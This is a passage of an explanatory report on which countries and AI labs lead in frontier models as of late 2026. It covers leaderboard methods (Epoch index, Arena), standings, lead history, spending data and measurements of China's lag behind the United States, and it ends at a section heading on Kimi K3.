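# Which countries and companies are most likely to lead in building advanced AI

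## What it means to lead in AI, and who could

Advanced AI now mostly means large general-purpose models, which developers train on enormous collections of text, code and images. These models can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains such models. About a dozen developers are serious contenders, most of them American or Chinese. Investors, governments and people deciding where to work want to know which of them will lead.

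Who leads in AI depends on the measure. A country or company leads when it is ahead on a stated measure at a stated date, and it can lose that lead. In *Who is winning the AI race*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Polyakova puts the United States ahead on capability and capital, China on cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine, whose drones now navigate and strike through Russian jamming, on battlefield adoption. Winning is a stronger claim than leading, and harder to define. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asked what a country would do with a lead of a year, or two at most, before its rivals caught up, and complained that advocates of racing had offered no plan.

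These are the developers that come up most often.

| Developer | Home | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | ChatGPT and the GPT models |
| Google | United States, with its DeepMind lab in London | The Gemini models; a large cloud business |
| Anthropic | United States | The Claude models, including the Fable and Mythos lines |
| SpaceXAI | United States | Elon Musk's Grok models, formerly under the name xAI |
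| Meta | United States | Owner of Facebook and Instagram; the Llama models |
| DeepSeek | China | Very cheap models |
| Moonshot | China | The Kimi models |
| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud group; the Qwen models |
| ByteDance | China | The company behind TikTok; the Doubao chatbot |
| Z.ai | China | The GLM models |
| Mistral | France | The best-known European developer |
| Cohere, with Aleph Alpha | Canada and Germany | Models for businesses and governments |

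### How a model is made and tested

Developers train a model in two stages. During pretraining, a large cluster of computers adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, to better predict the next fragment of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, because a good predictor of text can also compress it. In his view, the other techniques in use mostly harness the ability that pretraining has produced. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, credits this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

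Compute is the computing power used to research, train and run models. After training a model, a developer can keep its weights private and sell access to it over the internet, or release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. Chinese developers have tended to release open-weight models, although Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is not one, unlike its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max.

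A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an error range. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, a score of about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A gap of a point or two between models is therefore not evidence of a lead.

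### Five ways to be ahead

A company or country can lead in AI by having the best publicly available model, the best unreleased model, or the most resources. It can also lead by being the first to automate AI research or by having its AI used most widely in the economy. Different contenders can lead in different ways at the same time, and in late 2026 they probably do.

Having the best public model is the easiest kind of lead to check, since outsiders can run the tests themselves, and it is also the most crowded contest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the one that customers get,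 so the three-point gap is partly due to the method. Anthropic's published results also show Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable on a test called AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

Developers also have models that nobody outside the company can use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. They score 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the index, so the newest is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. OpenAI has disclosed one unreleased model, also from November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described the internal models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Some employees want the strongest models never to be released.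 If that view prevailed, outsiders would be less and less able to judge from public rankings who was ahead.

Outsiders cannot rank these hidden models, even though both companies have published their pretraining losses. To compute a loss, a developer takes text that the model has not seen, notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, and averages −log *p* over all the fragments. A lower loss means better prediction. Anthropic's newest model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, but the companies use different test data and different units. Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). OpenAI measures its loss on text from its own internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety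 Metric* (2026).

Measuring every model's loss on the same test data would not settle the matter either, because pretraining loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 only 137. Anthropic has no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model, and in early December observers were still urging Google to publish its own loss curve. The lack of a published curve is not evidence that Google has no strong unreleased model.

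Outside inspectors cannot fill the gap yet either. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic's data and staff, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

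Resources include money, chips, electricity, data and skilled people. The consultancy BCG (2026) compared countries on six such inputs and put the United States first, mainly for talent and capital, with China closing the gap on compute. But the ranking changes with the input. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American policy debates for looking only at semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure, and data on suppliers support this criticism. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on supply-chain chokepoints with data as of July 2026, reports that Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and that China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. All frontier labs rely on factories in Taiwan and the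 Netherlands, although neither country has a frontier lab.

Having the most compute does not guarantee having the best model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally guessed, and some of them were ahead of all rivals at the time. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments use so much of it.

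Research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. Some people think a lead in it matters most, because a company whose AI improves its own successors could pull away from the rest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI itself performs, but the labs have not yet agreed on a measure, and the existing evidence is about single companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in charge. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration can be doubted if one looks only at public models, but is hard to doubt once unreleased models are included.

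OpenAI has published less on this question. It says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*), and it hopes to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic has the best-documented case for this lead, though partly because METR has assessed no other lab in this way.

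China has a stronger claim to lead in use than its position in the model rankings suggests. On OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of traffic in July 2026 and American developers' models about 33%. Akimitsu cautions that this is a snapshot of one platform. The figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so they probably overstate China's share of total use a good deal. Price explains some of the appeal of Chinese models. Polyakova puts DeepSeek's V4 Flash at roughly 28 cents for output that costs $25 from Anthropic's best coding model. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that frontier capability will turn into a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting on adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems.

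### Betting on a country or on a company

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a standard economic measure of how far a few participants dominate a market. It is calculated by squaring each participant's share, adding up the squares and multiplying by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

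Akimitsu applied the index to the development of frontier models, using Epoch AI's records of which organisation released each one. By firm, the index was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. By country, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released through July, so 2025 is a fairer year for comparing countries with firms. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give a country index of about 4,040, roughly eight times the index by firm.

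The index counts the models each country or firm released, regardless of quality. A sample of 164 models in one year must include many that were far from the best, and each counts the same, which is how China comes out ahead of the United States in 2025. The figures therefore do not give anyone's chance of leading, but they illustrate why a forecaster can be confident about which country will lead and quite unsure about which company will.

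If only one company can have the top-scoring model on a given date, a country's chance of having it is the sum of its companies' chances. In an invented example, a forecaster gives Google 30%, Anthropic 30%, OpenAI 25%, SpaceXAI 3% and Meta 2%. The United States then has a 90% chance, even though no company has more than a 30% chance. If the lead passed from Anthropic to Google, a forecast that Anthropic would lead would be wrong, but a forecast that the United States would lead would still be right. A shortage of electricity or a legal pause on training could threaten the country's lead, because it would affect all of its companies together. JPMorganChase expects companies' success to track their country's fortunes more closely over time.

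The sum depends on the choice of country for each company. Epoch AI's entry for Google DeepMind lists the United Kingdom first, and counting Google as British in the example above would cut the American chance from 90% to 60%. Adding companies' chances also doesn't work for national totals. A country can have the most AI use or compute overall without being home to the largest single user or owner, so its chance of leading on those measures has to be estimated separately.

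### What makes a forecast checkable

In October 2026, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* asked in its headline which of the four would win the AI race in 2027, but acknowledged that no lab had defined winning in any filing. A prediction in those terms can't be proved wrong, because the forecaster can choose the measure afterwards. A usable forecast specifies the measure, the date, the candidates and their probabilities. For example, it could give Google a 35% chance of having the publicly available model with the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score on 31 December 2027, Anthropic 30%, OpenAI 25% and all other companies 10%. These probabilities are invented, but anyone could check the forecast on that date.

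Each of the four parts can go wrong. The measure has to specify who computes the score and under what settings, as Anthropic's comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra shows. The date matters because companies choose when to release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on holding the Mythos model back from February to June 2026, which likely gave up much of a lead of several months. The answer to which model was best in April 2026 might therefore depend on whether unreleased models count. The candidates have to cover every possibility, including "some other company", and the question has to specify in advance what happens if two of them merge. The probability has to be a number, because "likely" can be stretched to fit almost any result. A single outcome cannot refute a 30% forecast, but many such forecasts can be checked together, because events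 that a good forecaster rates at 30% should happen about three times in ten.

Nobody outside the labs can currently settle a bet on who has the best unreleased model. That may change, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Evaluators could settle such a bet if they tested both companies' internal models in the same way and were free to publish the scores.

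## Which company has the best models, and how often that changes

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can each reasonably claim to have the best public model of late 2026, depending on the ranking. Arena ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers, while Epoch AI's index ranks them by their results on graded tests. First place often differs between the two and changes several times a year on both.

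### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. When researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, took the scoring system from chess. Under the Elo system every player has a rating *R*, and the expected chance that A beats B is

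P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A leads B by 39 points. The exponent is −39/400, or −0.0975, and 10 to that power is about 0.80. A should therefore win 1/1.80, or about 56%, of votes. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 points to every model would not change any prediction. A 7-point lead means winning 51% of votes, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%.

Classic Elo adjusts ratings after each game, so they depend on the order of play. Arena now uses the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same formula but fits all the scores at once to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In those votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been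 talking to, so Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias.

Every score has a margin of error, and Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places a model could hold given that margin. In October 2025, when the site was called LMArena, its *Text Arena* (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 1,484, plus or minus 7, after 9,408 votes, sharing first place with another Anthropic model.

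### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't follow progress for long, because Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top of the scale within one to three years. Its index joins more than 50 benchmarks, easy and hard, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The idea is close to Elo, with a test in place of the opponent. A model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of

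1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all the values of *C*, *D* and *a* together from the results it has collected. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link the tests they took.

Hard tests are better at distinguishing strong models. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty *D* = 150 and slope *a* = 0.2, a model rated 150 scores 50% and one rated 160 scores 88%. Models rated 170 and 180 score 98% and 99.8%, a difference easily lost in noise.

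Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The method needs results between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out Elo-style ratings, including Arena's vote-based ones. Developers can choose which results to publish, and Epoch tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

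Epoch AI estimates its error ranges by repeating the calculation on 500 random resamplings of its data and reporting the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. It also found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). If that pace is steady, a three-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress.

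### Standings in autumn 2026

The table gives each American company's best-placed model on the two rankings.

| Company | Epoch index, data of 1 September 2026 (90% range) | Arena text ranking, 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | Claude Opus 5.5: 1,507 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) | None in the top 15 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 157.1 (155.2 to 159.6) | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,527 |
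| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6: 156.2 (154.5 to 158.3) | None in the top 15 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2: 155.2 (153.4 to 157.8) | Muse Wonder: 1,512 |

Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points on Epoch's figures, or about 20 days of progress, but their ranges overlap almost completely, so the two were effectively tied. Google was more than five points behind, or about four and a half months, although its best entry came from Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. The leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was about as far behind as Google.

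These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the whole Gemini 4 family. Anthropic's own version of the index covers the first two, but its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because Anthropic mixes internal benchmarks with public ones, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch's trend line would put the best model of mid-November at about 168, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, well below the 179.4 that Anthropic's version gives Fable 5.2. The gap could mean that progress sped up sharply in the autumn, that Anthropic's version gives higher scores to top models, or both. It is hard to say how much each contributes without Epoch's own scores for the November models.

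Google held the top three places in Arena's text ranking on 22 November (Arena, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth, with a score of 1,502. Gemini 4 Carbon should beat it in about 54% of votes, and should beat even the fifteenth-ranked model in only 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been out for only five days, was not in the top 15, and neither was its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which Arena had listed since September.

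A third ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing company with its own composite index. Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on that index in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable earned that score at its maximum effort setting, which lets the model work longest and costs the most. One setting lower, the leading models all tie at 62, Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

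Arena and Epoch disagree partly because Gemini 4 arrived between the two dates. But they also disagreed in the spring, when both rankings were current. On 8 April 2026, Arena ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first and GPT-5.4 sixth, according to *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a summary by the Japanese bank MUFG. Epoch's leader at the time was GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger and more expensive version of GPT-5.4, which scored 3.6 points above Opus 4.6.

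The larger reason is that the two measure different things. Arena describes its text ranking as a test of which model is best at everyday chat, where the extra ability of the newest models may hardly show. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is still one point above Fable 5.2 on Arena and one point below Fable 5. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.5 points, which is more than six months of progress. Epoch's index is the better guide to which company is closest to automating research or engineering, while Arena is the better guide to which chatbot people will like.

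### First place since 2023

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. In Epoch AI's data through June 2026, no later model stayed on top for much more than three months, and the median stay after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

Many of those changes were between models from the same company. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times since February 2024, but it was counting changes of model. Epoch's table of record holders, as of 1 September 2026, also contains 17 changes of model, and only nine of them moved first place to a different company.

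| Company in first place | From | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
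| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84, up to 1 September | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Excluding GPT-4's long first stretch in the lead, OpenAI's share is still 73%.

Arena's history looks quite different. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 as the leader in July 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. OpenAI has done much worse on Arena in the past year or so. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Anthropic was first in text, code and agent tasks on 7 July 2026, while Google's best model was seventh in text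 and OpenAI's was tenth. By November Google had moved from seventh to first.

Press accounts consider revenue and attention as well as test scores. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, describes OpenAI as seemingly unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google became the company to beat. By spring Anthropic had replaced Google, having passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool caught on. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which quickly joined the top models on important benchmarks. On Epoch's index, Google's lead in this period lasted 23 days, and Anthropic had not yet led as of April 2026. By October, Mint described OpenAI as close behind Anthropic again by some measures.

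The pace of releases helps explain why such stories go out of date so quickly. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) describes four major releases in four weeks at the end of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, Google followed with Gemini 3 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly declared a "code red".

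With a median stay of seven weeks, the top model would change about seven times a year. On this record, any particular model is very unlikely to stay on top for a year, since even GPT-4 lasted less than 365 days.

A bet on a company is much safer. In Epoch's table, the company in first place on a given day between 14 March 2023 and 1 September 2025 was also in first place exactly a year later about 60% of the time. OpenAI was first again a year later on 71% of the days it led, but on the 140 days when Anthropic or Google led, a different company was always first a year later. The 60% figure is only a rough starting point, because it comes from three and a half years of history with heavily overlapping one-year windows, and OpenAI's early head start won't recur. Still, anyone who gives the present leader much more than a 60% chance of leading a year from now needs a further reason.

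Close scores add another risk because Epoch recalculates all its scores as new results arrive. In its analysis of leads through June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Fable 5, 161.3 to 161.0. In the September data, Fable 5 led 162.5 to 161.7. A bet on which company would lead at the end of June would have paid out differently depending on when the parties checked. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference, and acknowledges that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

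### What people pay for

Spending is another sign of which models people prefer, and it costs them more than voting does. On 30 November 2026, developers using OpenRouter spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes the change to stronger paid demand for Google's models and stiffer competition.

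The result covers one platform on one day and leaves out subscriptions and direct contracts, so it can't show which company earns more. Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon also ended on 30 November. According to TecAdmin, it doubled that day from $2 to $4 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of text), so some customers may have rushed to finish work at the lower price.

Spending also depends on both quality and price. Between early January and mid-November, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell by 83%. A company can gain users while losing revenue share, or the reverse.

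For many tasks, buyers don't want the strongest model. On Artificial Analysis's test of strategy and operations work in July, Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost $3.48 per task, compared with $0.03. Businesses told Axios in April that they were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. OpenRouter's figures are therefore decent evidence of which models developers find worth the money this month, but weak evidence of which company has the most capable one.

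### Criticisms of the leaderboards

In the best-known dispute over Arena, a group of researchers reported in April 2025 that it let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one that did best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They also found that developers with more models and more votes on Arena tended to have higher top scores, though strong developers would probably release more models anyway. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, summarised the criticism at the time.

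Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a margin of error of plus or minus 7 points. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 3.6 points, and luck alone will on average make the best of the 27 scores about two standard errors, or 7 points, too high. That equals Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over second place in November 2026. The advantage from luck fades as new votes come in for the version that goes public. If the versions really differ, though, picking the one voters like best gives a lasting gain, which may have little to do with ability.

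Arena replied that its policy on testing before release had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it published scores only for the versions companies released. The reply is fair about luck, since a released model keeps collecting votes, but it is weaker on tuning models to please voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 adjusted for Arena, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that the released version ranked lower because it "has no tuning for that at all."

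Arena has also changed its methods several times since, and some changes alter the rankings. In October 2026 it rewrote a score for how well agents use the command line, because the old version measured only how fast a model recovered from an error and gave no credit to a model that made none. Many models changed position as a result. Some prediction markets pay out on Arena rankings, so a change in method can affect payouts.

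Benchmarks have the opposite problem. Their answers can be checked, but the best models soon score close to the maximum. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. No later model can improve meaningfully on any of these scores. The shortage of hard tests probably explains some of the uncertainty at the top of Epoch's index, where the 90% range for Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, compared with 3.3 for the older Opus 4.6.

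A score can also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, at a lower effort setting and a cost of $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both scores are records. Companies naturally publish the more flattering comparisons. Mowshowitz found that most of OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra showed it matching Anthropic's best scores at a much lower price, and that OpenAI had chosen the charts partly for that reason.

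The last difficulty is that companies restrict or withdraw some of their strongest models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, compared with 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

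Safeguards can lower the score of a public model too. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the model's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the published score is for a mixture of the two models. In June 2026, soon after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic temporarily withdrew it from all users after the US government intervened over a way to bypass its safeguards, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. Epoch measures a lead from one release date to the next, so Fable 5's 84 days in first place include the days when nobody outside Anthropic could use it.

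## How far China is behind the United States, and why

In late 2026 the best public Chinese models were probably six or seven months behind the best American ones. Published estimates range from a gap that has "effectively closed" to one of nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the gap. Some compare the scores of American and Chinese models on the same day. Others measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

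### Counting the gap in months

Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates of China's lag. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between those two days. It averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. Every model that held the top score was American. The newest models in the data are from December 2025, so the average doesn't cover 2026.

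The same method can measure the lag for a single model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to pass that score, on 18 November 2025, so China was five months behind when K2.6 came out. The lag then grew by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, so estimates made just after such a release will show a smaller lag than those made just before one.

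The estimated gap also depends on the index used. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months because K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 leads K2.6 by 3.7 points, which is about three months of progress.

There is also no agreed rule for measuring the lag of a Chinese model whose score falls between those of two American models, as most do. Counting from the older, weaker American model makes the lag too long, and counting from the newer, stronger one makes it too short. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores and read the date off the line.

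### Small differences in score, long differences in time

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions points out that Stanford measured the gap as a percentage, not as a time lag.

Only differences between Arena scores matter, so expressing a gap as a percentage has little meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink a 2.7% gap to 1.6%. With top ratings near 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Even this modest preference can go with a lag of many months, because Arena barely separates top models of different ages. For example, Opus 4.6 nearly ties with the much newer Fable 5.2.

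Benchmarks also make the gap look smaller when their questions are too easy. Bloomberg Intelligence put China 9% behind the United States in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the gap was 3% by early October, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests and Anthropic's model 83.4. About two months later, the best Chinese model was 28% behind on Artificial Analysis's index, with 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. Strong American releases in between explain some of the difference, but LiveBench and Artificial Analysis also use different tests.

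### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, and the questions in two of those benchmarks are not public.

| Benchmark | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
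|---|---|---|
| Three school mathematics competitions, average | 98% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

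Chinese models score about as well as American ones on the mathematics competitions, but the differences are much larger on the harder and private tests. GPT-5, from August 2025, had already scored about 92% on two of the three competitions when CAISI (2025) tested it, so later models had little room to improve.

Like Epoch, CAISI combines the results with item response theory, but it applies the formula to single tasks and leaves out the slope *a*. It reports capability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each plus or minus 28. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published results suggested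 a lag of about two months.

The method is open to several objections. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. On the nine benchmarks alone, those two tests and PortBench would carry half the weight, and DeepSeek did worst on those three. Outsiders can't check the private questions, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, an assumption Epoch's formula doesn't make. In CAISI's chart contrasting DeepSeek's results with its own, CAISI's side shows only benchmarks where DeepSeek lagged.

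CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them for their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Private questions have a clear advantage because developers can't have trained on them. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. This supports CAISI's view that public scores overstate Chinese models' abilities, but the eight-month figure still depends on how much weight each field should get.

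Later results were somewhat better for China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

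Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). That finding rests on 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the institute made the measurements.

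### Kimi K3

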